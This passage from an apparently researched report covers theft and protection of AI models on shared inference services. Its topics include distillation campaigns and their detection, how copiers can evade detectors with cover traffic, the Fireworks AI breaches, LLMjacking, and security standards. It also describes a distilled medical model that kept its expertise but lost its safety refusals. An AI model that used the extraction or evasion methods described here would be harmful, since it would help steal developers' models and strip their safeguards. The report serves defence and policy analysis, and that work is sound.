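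−Σₜ log *p*(*y*ₜ | *x*, *y*₁, …, *y*ₜ₋₁),

where *p* is the probability that the copy gives to each token of the original's answer. AI companies routinely do this with their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions.

A copy trained on a model's logits learns more from each answer than one trained on its text. *Towards Distillation-Resistant Large Language Models* (2026) explains that two prompts can lead to the same next token but very different logits, and a copy can learn from that difference. Returning only text therefore makes distillation less efficient and also blocks the cheapest form of parameter recovery.

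The copier can also ask for worked solutions, which show the copy how to reach an answer, or for grades, which a developer can use to reward a new model for answers that the stronger model rates highly. A narrow skill such as grading can take few queries to copy, even if a whole model takes many. In *JUDGESTEALER*, Sun, Lin and colleagues (2026) copied the grading ability of several models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, from their scores alone. Scores for four answers to one question also give six pairwise comparisons without further queries. With budgets of about 300 to 2,000 queries, the copies reached accuracies of up to 73% for scores and 87% for choosing the better of two answers.

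A copy's abilities depend on what the copier asked the original model. A copy trained on coding answers may write good code but remain mediocre at law, and it may lack the original's caution. *Black-Box Behavioral Distillation Breaks Safety Alignment in Medical LLMs* (2025) describes a copy, trained only on harmless exchanges, that reproduced much of a medical model's expertise but not its safety behaviour. This is unsurprising, since the training data contained no refusals. A copier who wanted the safeguards could also collect refusals, but has little commercial reason to pay for them.

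### The campaigns that companies and agencies describe

In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese AI companies of distilling its Claude models on a large scale. Its *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) reports more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributes over 13 million exchanges to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and 150,000 to DeepSeek.

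Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China, and it says the companies got access through resellers that run large networks of accounts. One network managed more than 20,000 accounts at once. DeepSeek's prompts included requests to grade answers and to write out the reasoning behind a finished response. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours. Anthropic linked the accounts to the companies through internet addresses, request metadata and other technical evidence. The DeepSeek accounts also shared payment methods and sent requests in coordinated patterns.

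OpenAI made similar complaints. ASIS International, a security professionals' association, reports that executives from both companies told a US House committee that they had detected distillation originating in China. Google counted over 100,000 prompts in an attempt to clone its Gemini chatbot, according to an NBC News report cited in *Reference-Based Distillation Detection in LLMs* (2026).

In September, three US security agencies extended the accusation in a joint advisory on distillation (NSA, CISA and FBI, 2026), which names DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI. The agencies say the companies have taken billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models over millions of requests since at least late 2024. They describe distillation as the core of the companies' development strategy and think the Chinese government probably knew about it.

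The advisory's lists of distilled models contain errors or ambiguities. It says DeepSeek distilled models including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. Those two models came out in August and September 2025, months after the original R1, so they could only have helped with later versions. The list for Moonshot includes gpt-oss-20b, whose weights OpenAI has published. These problems do not refute the main accusation, but they make the advisory unreliable on which answers were used to train which model.

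#### Replies from China

The Chinese embassy in Washington rejected the earlier accusations, calling a White House memo on the subject "pure slander", according to PC Gamer. TechRadar quotes the embassy as saying that Beijing takes intellectual property seriously. These replies come from the government, not from the accused companies. According to a commentary from Fudan University in Shanghai, the dispute is part of US policy and is likely to lead to export controls and sanctions aimed at models and algorithms.

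#### How much of China's progress does distillation explain?

Anthropic attributes the accused companies' rapid advances "in significant part" to American models. Dmitri Alperovitch, a co-founder of the security company CrowdStrike quoted by Just Security, also calls distillation part of the reason. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser who wrote the memo, argued that the copies' abilities may not hold up over time, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). The agencies make the strongest claim, calling distillation the core of development.

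ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology, disputes how Anthropic and the White House interpret the reseller networks. It describes a large, open market in which ordinary Chinese developers buy access to Claude for as little as 10% of the official price. Many accounts in these networks may therefore serve people who only want to use the model. Anthropic acknowledges that resellers mix distillation with unrelated requests, so the number of accounts is weaker evidence of distillation than the number of exchanges it traced to each company.

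If each exchange averaged 1,000 tokens, all 16 million would total 16 billion tokens. DeepSeek trained V3 on 14.8 trillion, about 900 times as many. Answers on this scale could not replace most of a large model's training data, but they could matter a great deal in the last stages of training, which use much less. DeepSeek used about 800,000 examples generated with R1 to teach several smaller open models to reason. The campaigns were big enough to pass on valuable skills, but the published counts are not enough to determine how much weaker the Chinese models would have been without these answers. Only the accused companies could find out, by training the same model with and without them.

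### What can stop an authorised customer?

Encryption, TEEs and separate virtual machines can all work correctly while a paying customer builds a training set.

Confidential computing can make distillation harder to detect. In a service like Cohere's Model Vault Encrypted, the operator cannot search prompts for suspicious patterns and can only judge requests by their size and timing. A model owner that wants to examine the text would have to put a detector inside the TEE and tell tenants about it, because tenants check the software before sending their data.

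Controls on accounts are more useful. Suppose a copier needs *N* answers, each account can obtain *q* of them before reaching its quota, and each new account costs *c* to set up. The accounts then cost

*cN* / *q*.

Lower quotas and stricter identity checks both raise this cost. But quotas alone would have done little to stop the campaigns Anthropic described. Their 16 million exchanges were spread over 24,000 accounts, an average of about 670 each, which is unremarkable for a business customer. The operator has to link related accounts and apply the quota to the group.

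Shared payment details, internet addresses and synchronised timing help link accounts to each other. Anthropic has also tightened its checks on educational, security-research and start-up accounts, the types fraudsters used most often. The NSA, CISA and FBI suggest looking for new accounts that immediately use their full allowance and for subscriptions with unusually heavy use. Because copiers spread requests across cloud providers and resellers, the agencies want those companies to compare records. An operator that serves someone else's model should therefore give the model's owner enough usage data to link accounts, without sharing tenants' prompts.

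Stolen credentials weaken all of these defenses. An attacker who takes over a real tenant's account gets its verified identity, higher quota and normal-looking history, and the tenant pays the bill. Per-tenant alerts on sudden changes in volume or subject give the operator a chance to notice the takeover.

Leaked logs are worse, because they already contain prompts paired with answers. Tom's Hardware reports that some resellers keep their customers' prompts and outputs and sell them as training data. Someone who buys these logs can copy the model without sending it any requests, so the operator sees only the original customers' ordinary questions. The same is true of an intruder who copies an operator's abuse-monitoring logs. Operators can limit the loss by deleting logs quickly and encrypting each tenant's logs with a separate key, but this doesn't protect answers a reseller has saved. Lawfare,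 a US publication on law and national security, expects the grey market to adapt to any restriction short of an outright ban.

#### Hidden reasoning

Many services hide a model's full reasoning and show customers only a summary or the final answer. This withholds some of the most useful material for training a copy, which explains why DeepSeek asked Claude to reconstruct its reasoning. Moonshot later tried something similar.

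Reasoning can also leak in other ways. In October 2026 the security company Xint reported a flaw in OpenAI's compaction, a process that shortens a long conversation so that the model can continue it. The flaw let researchers move reasoning traces from one model to another, according to *Stolen AI Reasoning Could Help China Build Cheaper Rivals* (Townsend, 2026). Xint says this could make distillation cheaper. This is plausible, but training a competitive copy takes much more than moving a trace between models, so the finding mainly supports binding saved reasoning to one model and one tenant.

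### Spotting a copier in the traffic

A single distillation prompt often looks harmless. Liu, Guo and Dong (2026), in *An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks*, therefore compare batches of 1,500 prompts with past traffic from normal users. They convert each prompt into an embedding, as a semantic cache does, and measure the difference between the new batch *X* and a normal batch *Y* as

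(average similarity within *X*) + (average similarity within *Y*) − 2 × (average similarity between *X* and *Y*).

If both batches cover the same topics in the same way, the result is close to zero. The detector learns its alarm threshold by comparing normal batches with each other, so the operator does not need examples of attacks.

| Share of the batch sent by the attacker | Batches detected |
|---|---|
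| 100%, 50% or 25% | 100% |
| 10% | 93.7% |
| 5% | 59.0% |
| None | 0.3% (false alarms) |

An older detector, PRADA, caught only 18.9% of batches at the 5% level and raised false alarms on 7.3% of normal ones.

Even a 0.3% false-alarm rate produces many false alarms on a busy service. Suppose an operator checks 10,000 batches a day and ten of them contain 5% attack traffic. The detector would flag about six of those ten, along with 30 normal batches. That many alarms is manageable if a person reviews each one, but the detector would be a bad basis for closing accounts automatically. Real traffic may also produce more false alarms than the tests did. Many of the "normal" test prompts came from standard datasets of film reviews, news and quiz questions, whereas a real customer's prompts can change subject overnight when the customer launches a new product.

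A copier can try to evade the detector by mixing the attack with other traffic. To keep 16 million exchanges at 5% of traffic, it would need another 304 million requests as cover. Those would be too expensive to buy, but a reseller's other customers provide them for free. A copier can also imitate normal prompts more closely. Liu and colleagues had more trouble detecting attacks built from Wikipedia text than ones that used fixed templates, and Sun and colleagues report that they could still copy judges despite anomaly detection.

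### Feeding a suspected copier useless or altered answers

*Let Them Steal* (Dai and Dong, 2026) proposes wasting a copier's queries instead of blocking them. Some copying programs pick their next question from names and concepts in the last answer. The defence, called Knowledge Trap, gives each session a suspicion score based on the length of its prompts, words such as "define" and "explain", and how long the session has been running. Once the score passes a threshold, the service adds a remark about a true but useless topic, such as an obsolete medical theory. If the program asks about that topic, the next answer leads it to more topics from a network of 1,500 useless ones.

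Dai and Dong tested this defense on GPT-4.1 with medical, financial and legal questions and budgets of 100 to 2,000 queries. It reduced the copy's agreement with the original by a modest 6.2% on average. Accuracy for legitimate users did not fall, but the test used benchmark questions to represent those users. A student who spends an evening asking a chatbot to explain things would match several of the warning signs, so an operator should measure false alarms on its own users' long sessions before using the defense.

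An attacker can delay the trap by splitting queries across sessions. The trap also has less effect on attackers who don't base their questions on earlier answers. Anthropic's description of tens of thousands of variations on a prepared prompt suggests that at least some large campaigns work this way.

In an advisory, the NSA, CISA and FBI recommend that companies subtly alter their responses to suspected copiers to make them less useful as training data. The advisory also describes copiers who already test answers for signs of such countermeasures and automatically switch to another route when a company blocks them. Anthropic is developing such safeguards and hopes they will not affect legitimate customers.

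If an operator alters answers for an account flagged by mistake, the tenant may rely on slightly worse medical or legal answers without noticing, whereas a tenant who is wrongly blocked will notice and complain. An operator would do better to respond to an alarm by lowering the account's quota and asking for proof of identity, and to alter answers only for accounts that a person has reviewed.

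## What has gone wrong in practice, and which controls were missing?

In October 2026, attackers broke into Fireworks AI, an inference provider with more than 10,000 customers, and gained access to some customers' secrets, parts of their datasets and incomplete model weights. Published accounts describe stolen credentials and a compromised supplier, not a tenant escaping from a container or a GPU partition. Security researchers have crossed the boundary between tenants at several model-hosting services through shared networks and credentials, without attacking the GPU.

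### The Fireworks AI breaches

Fireworks runs open-weight models for other companies and lets them train their own versions. On 6 October, it found that somebody was misusing its internal credentials. According to *Fireworks AI Breach* (David, 2026), the attacker used them to read environment variables in customers' evaluation jobs, which test how well a model performs. These variables are settings that a program receives when it starts, and customers had stored API keys and tokens in them so that the jobs could use other services. Fireworks has not said how the attacker got the internal credentials.

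On 23 October, a cloud company that hosted Fireworks' research and development machines had its own security incident. The next day, the attacker reached the development machines through that company and ran a program on them, which exposed more customer data. Fireworks detected this the same day, according to *Fireworks AI更新安全事件通报* (杨, 2026), a Chinese-language summary of its bulletin.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
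|---|---|
| 6 October | Fireworks finds that somebody is misusing its internal credentials |
| 7 October | An attacker uses credentials held by Fireworks to read Uber's data |
| 9 October | Fireworks publishes its first bulletin and notifies Uber, which cuts the connection |
| 23 October | The cloud company hosting Fireworks' development machines has a security incident |
| 24 October | The attacker reaches those machines and runs a program |
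| 29 October | An attacker places a tampered extension in the coding company Cursor's marketplace |
| 2 November | Fireworks tells Notion, which makes workplace software, about a small exposed dataset |
| 6–8 November | Fireworks tells Notion that customer data may be involved, then confirms which data |
| 9 November | Fireworks announces that attackers accessed some customers' secrets, datasets and incomplete weights |
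| 10 November | Uber files breach notices with US states |

In its first bulletin, Fireworks said it had no evidence of access to customers' models, datasets, training data or inference traffic. A month later, Fireworks and the security company Palo Alto Networks had found that the attacker accessed some models and datasets. The attacker had also seen account and billing information, including invoices and balances. Claims Journal's *Nvidia-Backed Fireworks AI Notifies Customers of Its Second Hack in Weeks* (2026), a reprinted Bloomberg report, cites a person familiar with the matter who said the October 24 breach involved tens of thousands of files, some of which held customer data.

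Accounts differ on which break-in exposed the weights. Claims Journal links the exposure to the misused credentials, while KIberblick's *Notion-AI-Chats beim Fireworks-Angriff erbeutet* (2026), a German report, links it to the development machines. Narrower credentials might have protected the weights if Claims Journal is right, but if KIberblick is right, the more important mistake was letting development machines hold or reach customers' models.

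"Incomplete" could also mean either weights saved partway through training, which may work almost as well as the finished model, or only some of the finished model's files, which may not run at all. An owner whose weights were accessed should assume that the thief can use them until Fireworks shows otherwise.

Fireworks reports that the attack did not affect its Inference, Training SDK and Nexus products, and that it has no evidence that prompts or answers leaked from its inference traffic. It does not store payment card numbers. It attributes the attack to a financially motivated group that sells stolen access to language models. Bot Mutiny's *Fireworks AI Breach Exposed Uber Driver Licenses* (2026) points out that this attribution comes from Fireworks itself. The investigation is still open, so the list of affected data could grow again.

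### How the damage reached Uber, Cursor and Notion

In their own published accounts, three of Fireworks' customers trace their losses to Fireworks, but none confirms that a single intrusion caused all the losses.

**Uber.** Delgado (2026) reports in *Uber Breach Exposes 149,346 Driver's Licenses via Vendor* that an attacker obtained driver's licence images and other personal data of 149,346 people. The data was in cloud storage that Uber had set up for Fireworks. The attacker logged in with Fireworks' valid credentials, so Uber's alerts did not go off. The theft happened a day after Fireworks discovered the misuse and two days before it told Uber. Fireworks could perhaps have prevented the theft by suspending every customer's connection on 6 October, although it may not yet have known which credentials the attacker had.

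**Cursor.** Cursor's *An update on our recent security incident* reports that Cursor had given Fireworks a key to a read-only storage area containing records of coding sessions, mostly from 2025, for use in training models. The attacker got the key and copied data from the storage area. A few of the records contained passwords or API keys that Cursor had failed to remove. The attacker used these to get into some of Cursor's business software, where they found archived source code, customer support messages and more credentials.

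One of those credentials let the attacker put a malicious copy of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, into the cache behind Cursor's extension marketplace. It stayed there for about 11 hours, and up to 5,000 users may have received it. The attacker did not reach the separate system that Cursor uses to ship its own application, or obtain the keys that sign its releases. That separation probably prevented a much larger attack, because a tampered Cursor update could have reached far more people.

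**Notion.** Notion used Fireworks to run open-weight models and to classify chats for Insights, a feature that shows companies how their staff use AI. The attacker obtained chat transcripts from Insights. Notion estimates that fewer than 1% of its workspaces may have been affected. The transcripts were not labelled with an author or workspace, but people often put names, contracts or passwords in their chats. On 17 November, Gonzales reported in *Notion Breach Fallout* (2026) that the exposed data also included API keys for other companies' services.

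Fireworks had promised Notion not to keep its data, but KIberblick quotes Notion's finding that "data was retained from the Fireworks endpoints that we used". This appears to conflict with Fireworks' statement that its inference service keeps nothing by default and was not affected by the breach. One possible explanation is that the classification jobs ran through another part of the platform, such as batch processing, where a customer uploads a file of requests. Fireworks temporarily closed self-service dataset uploads and downloads for batch inference after the breach, which fits this explanation but does not confirm it.

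A tenant can't verify a no-retention promise by reading a contract, but it can send less data, remove names and passwords first, and ask exactly which endpoints the promise covers. Attestation that the service runs audited software that cannot store prompts would be stronger evidence than the contract.

### Stolen access to models

Attackers who steal an API key often want to use models rather than copy them. They sell the access to other people, and the key's owner gets the bill. Security companies call this LLMjacking. Google and its security subsidiary Mandiant found fraudulent charges of more than $100,000 in a single day, according to *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches* (Greig, 2026). Some organisations' bills reached $1 million before they cut off the access.

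If a company is losing $100,000 a day, an alert that arrives at 8 p.m. and isn't acted on until 8 the next morning means another $50,000 lost. A limit that automatically stops requests would help more than an email about unusual spending, although a low limit could interrupt a legitimate tenant's service. Google and Mandiant also found that some groups break in and others sell the access. Buyers can use that access for distillation as well as for ordinary requests.

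Fireworks was one of many targets. In *“Black October” for AI Developer Platforms*, Read and McCarthy (2026) of Wiz counted at least nine such platforms that disclosed incidents in October, and three more in early November. One was Brev, an NVIDIA service that gives developers access to GPU machines. Read and McCarthy say the attackers used AI agents. Arghire (2026), in *AI-Linked Breaches Mount as WorkOS, Northflank, Trigger.dev Disclose Hacks*, similarly reports that attackers collected AI access tokens and used AI tools to automate their work. Automation would let one group quickly test stolen credentials at many companies, so an operator may have little time to revoke them.

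#### Companies that hold other companies' keys

A thief can get more from a company that stores many customers' keys than from any one customer. Braintrust, which helps companies test AI applications, stored its customers' keys for model providers. SecurityWeek reported that a breach there affected at least one customer, and three others noticed suspicious jumps in their AI use. Braintrust advised every customer with stored keys to replace them.

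Gateways such as LiteLLM, which a company may use to route requests to several model providers, create a similar risk because they can hold a key for each provider. Microsoft's *When AI infrastructure becomes the target* (Gund and Maniath, 2026) describes attacks on exposed AI systems in which intruders exploited LiteLLM gateways, collected credentials and installed software to mine cryptocurrency. A gateway that stores provider keys therefore needs as much protection as the models behind it.

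In *Trusted by Default*, Morrow, Johnstone and Read (2026) observed an attacker using credentials from an Amazon cloud account associated with Qubole, a data-processing company. Qubole's customers had set up their own cloud accounts to trust this one. Between 14 and 26 October, the attacker used that trust to enter several customers' accounts and collect secrets and stored data. Qubole is not an inference provider, but a model owner creates the same kind of trust when it lets an operator fetch weights from its storage.

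#### Servers open to anyone

Some operators don't require a key. In January 2026, the security companies SentinelOne and Censys reported that about 175,000 internet addresses in 130 countries had exposed Ollama, a program for running models on one's own machine. By default, Ollama accepts connections only from the same machine, so someone had changed that setting or used software that forwarded outside requests to it. Many of the addresses belonged to home internet connections, so the figure is a poor guide to how professional clusters are set up.

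Strangers can use an exposed server's computing power for free. If the server runs a private model, they can also query the model without limits, and the server's management functions may let them copy it. Putting the server behind a gateway that requires a login prevents most of this.

### When researchers crossed between tenants

In 2024, Wiz disclosed flaws at three services that ran customers' models or code. As ordinary customers, its researchers could upload and run their own, so they started with far more access than a tenant who only sends prompts.

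Hugging Face hosts models and runs them for visitors. The researchers uploaded a model whose file ran code when the service loaded it. From inside the container, they could obtain the identity of the underlying machine and use it to explore the cluster and read secrets. An attacker could then have reached other customers' private models. In a separate Hugging Face service that hosts applications, the researchers could write to a shared store of container images, which might have let them replace other customers' images. Hugging Face fixed both problems.

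Replicate, another model-hosting service, ran the Wiz researchers' container with access to a network connection that belonged to one of Replicate's own components. The connection led to a queue of requests from many customers. An attacker could have tampered with the queue to read other customers' prompts and change the answers they received. Wiz reported the flaw in January 2024, and Replicate fixed it before Wiz published the details in May.

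Wiz gained the most access at SAP AI Core, where companies train and run models alongside SAP's business software. A customer's job could bypass the filter meant to restrict its network traffic. Several internal services behind the filter required no password. Some held customers' code and training data, and one gave the researchers administrator rights over the cluster. With those rights, an attacker could have reached other customers' models and their credentials for outside cloud accounts. SAP fixed the flaws before Wiz published them in July 2024.

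In all three cases, the operators had put a boundary around each customer's code but trusted network connections that started inside it. None of the attacks read another tenant's GPU memory or broke MIG, and at SAP the researchers became cluster administrators without escaping their container. Wiz chose which services to examine and reported its successes, so these three findings do not show how many hosting services had such flaws.

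A mistake can expose answers even without an attacker. On 23 September 2025, Google discovered that its Vertex AI service had sent some responses to the wrong recipients. Google Cloud's *Security bulletins* report that the problem, now fixed, affected only certain third-party models when they handled streaming requests, in which the service sends an answer piece by piece. Encrypting each answer for its intended tenant inside the TEE should make it unreadable to anyone else, if the mix-up happens after encryption.

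Attackers can also get in through a tenant's own software. In July 2026, the cloud platform Modal Labs blamed a break-in on a security gap in a customer's code, not a flaw in its own systems, according to Fortune (2026).

### How common are these weaknesses?

No published survey counts how many inference operators use per-tenant keys, clear GPU memory or separate development from production. The closest is ClusterMAX, a rating of GPU clouds by the research company SemiAnalysis. Its second edition, in November 2025, covered 84 providers and included security among ten categories. The reviewers looked at things like security certification and the separation of tenants' networks. The ratings sort providers into tiers but don't show how many lack a particular control. Many of the providers also rent out whole machines and leave the inference software to the tenant.

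Prompt caches have been better tested. Gu and colleagues found prompt caching at 8 of the 17 providers they audited, and detected caches shared between different users at seven of those eight. They ran their tests in 2024, and the largest providers now separate customers' caches, so this sharing is probably less common today.

The evidence for the other controls comes from incidents and from repairs that companies announced afterwards. This evidence is imperfect because companies that suffer and disclose a breach may differ from the rest, and a company that "tightens" network access after a breach may already have had reasonable restrictions.

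### Which controls were missing?

The last column of the table shows whether keeping encryption keys in an HSM would have been enough to prevent the failure.

| Control | Failure it could have stopped or reduced | Evidence that it is often absent | Would HSM-held keys have been enough? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tenant-scoped credentials | Fireworks' internal credentials reaching several customers' accounts; the Qubole intrusions | Repeated incidents; no survey | No, the attackers used valid credentials |
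| Separation of development from production | Exposure of customer data through Fireworks' development machines | One confirmed case; no survey | No, if those machines could read the data |
| Per-tenant keys | Possibly the exposure of weights and datasets at Fireworks | No public details of Fireworks' keys; no survey | Unknown |
| Key policies that administrators cannot change alone | An intruder granting themselves permission to decrypt weights | No published case at an inference provider; no survey | No, the HSM would apply the new policy |
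| Cache separation | Tenants guessing each other's prompts | Shared caches at 7 of 17 providers in 2024 | No |
| Network segmentation | Wiz's access at SAP AI Core and Replicate | Researchers' findings; no survey of internal networks | No |
| Clearing of GPU memory | Leaks such as LeftoverLocals | Laboratory evidence only; no survey | No, the data is already decrypted |
| Logging of key use, with alerts | Slow discovery of the access to Uber's data | Uber's alerts missed valid logins; no survey | No, a KMS does not log the use of API keys or storage logins |
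| Limits on outbound data | Bulk copying from Uber's and Cursor's storage | Several incidents; no survey | No |

**Credentials.** The strongest evidence concerns credentials that gave access to too much, lasted too long or worked from anywhere. Giving each tenant's servers a separate identity can limit access to files as well as keys, and that identity's credentials can expire within an hour or so, which leaves a thief little time to use them. Neither measure helps if the attacker controls the service that issues the credentials, so that service needs its own protection.

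Restricting where a credential works would also help. After its breach, Cursor limited access to its service providers, where possible, so that stolen credentials do not work from other locations. Uber could have accepted Fireworks' logins only from the machines that needed them. An attacker would then have had to send requests through one of those machines, which would have been harder and might have left more evidence. The restriction would offer little protection if the attacker had already broken into one of those machines.

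**Development machines.** Fireworks' development machines were in another company's cloud, so Fireworks depended on that company's security as well as its own. The simplest rule is to keep real customer data and working production credentials off such machines and test with made-up data. When engineers need a real example to find a bug, they can ask the tenant for permission and delete the copy afterwards. Fireworks has since moved some training jobs to an isolated environment with extra network and storage protection, and removed excess permissions from its accounts.

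A useful alert has to be based on what an account does after logging in. Suppose a supplier normally reads 2,000 records a day and the storage system caps it at 5,000. Copying 149,346 records would take about a month, which gives somebody time to notice. The same cap would not protect a small adapter, whose theft is easier to spot in the KMS log.

Good logs also help after a break-in. Fireworks needed about a month to find that attackers had reached models and datasets, and has since strengthened its logging. During that month, customers had little reason to replace credentials or warn their own users. An operator should keep its access logs in a separate account, where the people and services being logged cannot alter them.

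**Encryption keys.** None of the published accounts reports that an attacker copied a KEK, the theft an HSM is designed to prevent. The attacker at Uber had a valid login, so the storage would presumably have decrypted the files wherever the key was kept. Fireworks' evaluation jobs needed readable API keys to work. In LLMjacking, the model provider accepts a stolen token without requiring an encryption key. In the Storm-0558 attack, by contrast, an HSM could have stopped the attackers from copying Microsoft's signing key.

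The incomplete weights at Fireworks are the one possible exception. If the attacker copied files from storage and lacked permission to unwrap their DEKs, encryption with a separate KEK for each tenant would have kept the weights unreadable. A software KMS could also have done this if the attacker could not reach its keys. If the attacker took the weights through a service or machine that was allowed to decrypt them, an HSM would still have unwrapped the DEKs.

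## How much protection do standards and AI developers call for?

The number of controls an operator needs depends on who is likely to attack it. Anthropic and Google both use a scale that RAND (2024), a US research organisation, drew up after interviewing 32 specialists from AI companies, government and the security industry. The scale has five security levels, and each includes everything in the levels below it.

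| Level | Attackers it should usually stop | Some of what it adds for weights |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs and untargeted mass attacks | Access controls and logs; encryption where practical |
| 2 | Professionals making a moderate or untargeted effort | Weights only on servers; all keys in a KMS |
| 3 | Criminal groups, industrial spies and insiders | Dedicated machines for weights; software that lets staff use the weights but makes copying them hard |
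| 4 | Routine operations by leading state hackers, who can run over 100 a year | Confidential computing; hardware limits on output; four independent layers of defence |
| 5 | The few operations that the most capable states treat as top priority | Complete network isolation; eight independent layers of defence |

RAND leaves insiders out of level 2, so an operator that worries about its own administrators should start at level 3. The specialists largely agreed on the first two levels but disagreed much more about the top two. Some thought level 3 would stop every attacker, while others thought nothing would seriously hinder the strongest states. Levels 4 and 5 are therefore informed judgements that nobody has tested against real attackers.

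### What levels 4 and 5 mean for inference

At level 4, the key for the weights should be usable only inside a TEE that runs audited and signed code. RAND also calls for a strict list of permitted software and for builds that meet level 3 of SLSA, a standard for showing where software came from and that nobody tampered with it. Guards should protect the machines, the operator should log everyone who enters, and nobody should be allowed to bring other devices near the machines.

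In mid-2024 RAND considered confidential computing promising but not ready for production. Operators can now buy it for large models, which makes level 4 more realistic. However, cheap physical attacks have since broken server TEEs, so the guards matter more than they seemed to in 2024. A later RAND guide, *Confidential Computing, Secure Enclaves, and Attestation*, is unreliable on this point because it repeats a company's description of hardware enclaves as tamper-proof against physical access.

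RAND did not think anyone could reach level 5 in 2024. Its report recommends keeping weights on a completely isolated network except when they are in use for customers, but does not settle how to serve customers securely. One suggestion is a device like an HSM that runs a model and returns answers without releasing the weights.

In March 2026, Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues published the first draft of a level 5 standard, *SL5 Standard for AI Security*. It describes an attack equivalent to 1,000 experts working for years with up to $1 billion. Their group, the SL5 Task Force, includes security staff from AI companies and wants those companies to be able to reach level 5 by 2028 or 2029.

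The draft puts every machine that can read the weights in a "Weight Enclave", an isolated network inside one building. Accelerators there run only signed code, encrypt their links to each other and resist physical tampering. Current chips do not fully meet these requirements. For example, NVIDIA's Blackwell GPUs rely on the CPU's TEE to isolate their memory and check their code. Thiergart and colleagues also warn that an attacker could combine several approved operations to copy data out, which current chips cannot prevent.

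The draft also bans all connections to outside networks, so a company could not run a public API under it. The draft is mainly useful for models that a company keeps for its own research. Level 5 is mainly a reason to keep some models off a shared inference cluster.

### What the three developers promise

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates what the company will do itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic promises to maintain or improve its existing ASL-3 protections. It recommends security "roughly in line with RAND SL4" across the industry once models can replace rare weapons experts or automate AI research, but says it cannot commit to this alone. Earlier versions of the policy promised to pause development if the required protections weren't ready, as Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. Anthropic now promises to delay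 only in certain circumstances, such as when it has a clear lead over its competitors.

In 2024 Anthropic planned to give staff only temporary access to weights under ASL-3, with a colleague's approval, and to use fake weights to help detect intruders, according to its history of the policy (Anthropic, 2026). In May 2025 Anthropic excluded sophisticated insiders from the attackers that ASL-3 security has to stop. This leaves a significant gap for a company that rents machines, especially if the exclusion also covers skilled administrators at the cloud provider.

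Anthropic plans to do more than it has committed to. Its Frontier Safety Roadmap (Anthropic, 2026), updated in October, sets a target of July 2027 for a long list of security improvements, which now includes the physical security of data centres. In May the company doubted that isolated networks were feasible within one or two years. After building a prototype, it now plans to run some inference in isolated environments "in the near future". The prototype mostly tested how isolation affects productivity, not physical security. According to Anthropic's *Previous goals* (2026), the company has also built a tool that checks whether answers come from a particular set of weights. The tool could reveal that someone has swapped or altered the model, but it doesn't prevent theft.

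Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) reached version 3.1 in April. According to an independent review, *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, Google now sets "Security Level 2+" for misuse risks. This is RAND's level 2 plus protection against insiders and well-resourced non-state attackers, so it covers nearly the same attackers as level 3. The 2025 version reserved level 4 for models that could fully automate the work of any Google team improving AI, according to iTnews' *Google's revised AI safety framework adds manipulation protection*.

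In its *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI commits to sufficiently reducing the risks of a model with "High" capabilities before deploying it, and to applying safeguards during development if a model reaches "Critical". OpenAI's leaders decide what is sufficient. In August 2026 the company introduced emergency safeguards, and eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* noted that these might or might not become permanent. Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises* reports that OpenAI's controls align with ISO 27001 and SOC 2. Auditors can check a company against these general security standards, but passing doesn't show that the company could keep model weights from a state attacker.

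These promises are hard to rank. Google names a level of protection, Anthropic gives the most detail about its plans, and OpenAI leaves itself the most discretion. None of the promises shows how well a company's defences work today.

### Which requirements are binding?

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to provide adequate cybersecurity for the models and the infrastructure they run on. Developers can show compliance by following the EU's voluntary code of practice. Companies that sign it state which attackers they intend to stop, encrypt unreleased weights in storage and in transit, and use attested TEEs "as appropriate". Weights count as unreleased even if customers can query the model, as long as they can't download it.

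California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act requires large developers to publish and follow a safety framework that covers how they secure unreleased weights. The act sets no minimum level of security, so a developer that promises little can comply easily. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* is the company's published framework for both the California act and the EU code.

US federal guidance on storing weights is advisory. In *Deploying AI Systems Securely* (2024), the NSA, CISA and partner agencies recommend isolating stored weights, for example in a restricted network zone or with an HSM. An ordinary HSM can protect the keys but is too small to store a 140 GB model. Newer federal measures are more about which models the government can see. The America First Policy Institute discusses disclosure to the government under Executive Order 14409, from June 2026. A voluntary testing scheme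 followed in August, and Park reports in *White House AI framework excludes open-weight models from federal security review* that it excludes models with public weights.

| Document | Status | Outside check |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Binding on developers of the most capable models | The EU's AI Office |
| EU code of practice | Voluntary, as a way to comply with the Act | The AI Office, for companies that sign |
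| California's law | Binding, but developers choose their own security level | The state's attorney general can sue |
| Anthropic's policy | Voluntary | A yearly outside review of whether Anthropic followed its procedures |
| Google's and OpenAI's frameworks | Voluntary | Mostly internal |
| RAND's levels, the level 5 draft and the NSA and CISA guidance | Advice | None, unless a contract requires one |

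Anthropic's yearly review doesn't assess whether the company's security works. Anthropic must also have outside experts review a risk report, but only if the report covers a model that can automate AI research and leaves out important information, or if the trust that oversees the company asks for a review.

These laws are aimed at the largest developers. A hospital that rents space for its own fine-tuned model usually can't rely on them, so it should write the controls it needs into its contract with the operator.

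### Can a limit on outbound traffic stop weight theft?

An intruder who has reached the weights still has to get them out of the cluster. Sending *S* bytes over a connection that carries *B* bits per second takes

*T* = 8*S* / *B* seconds.

| Stolen data | 1 Gbit/s | 10 Mbit/s | 1 Mbit/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 140 GB model | 19 minutes | 31 hours | 13 days |
| The same model, compressed 5 times | 4 minutes | 6 hours | 2.6 days |
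| The same model, compressed 14 times | 80 seconds | 2.2 hours | 22 hours |
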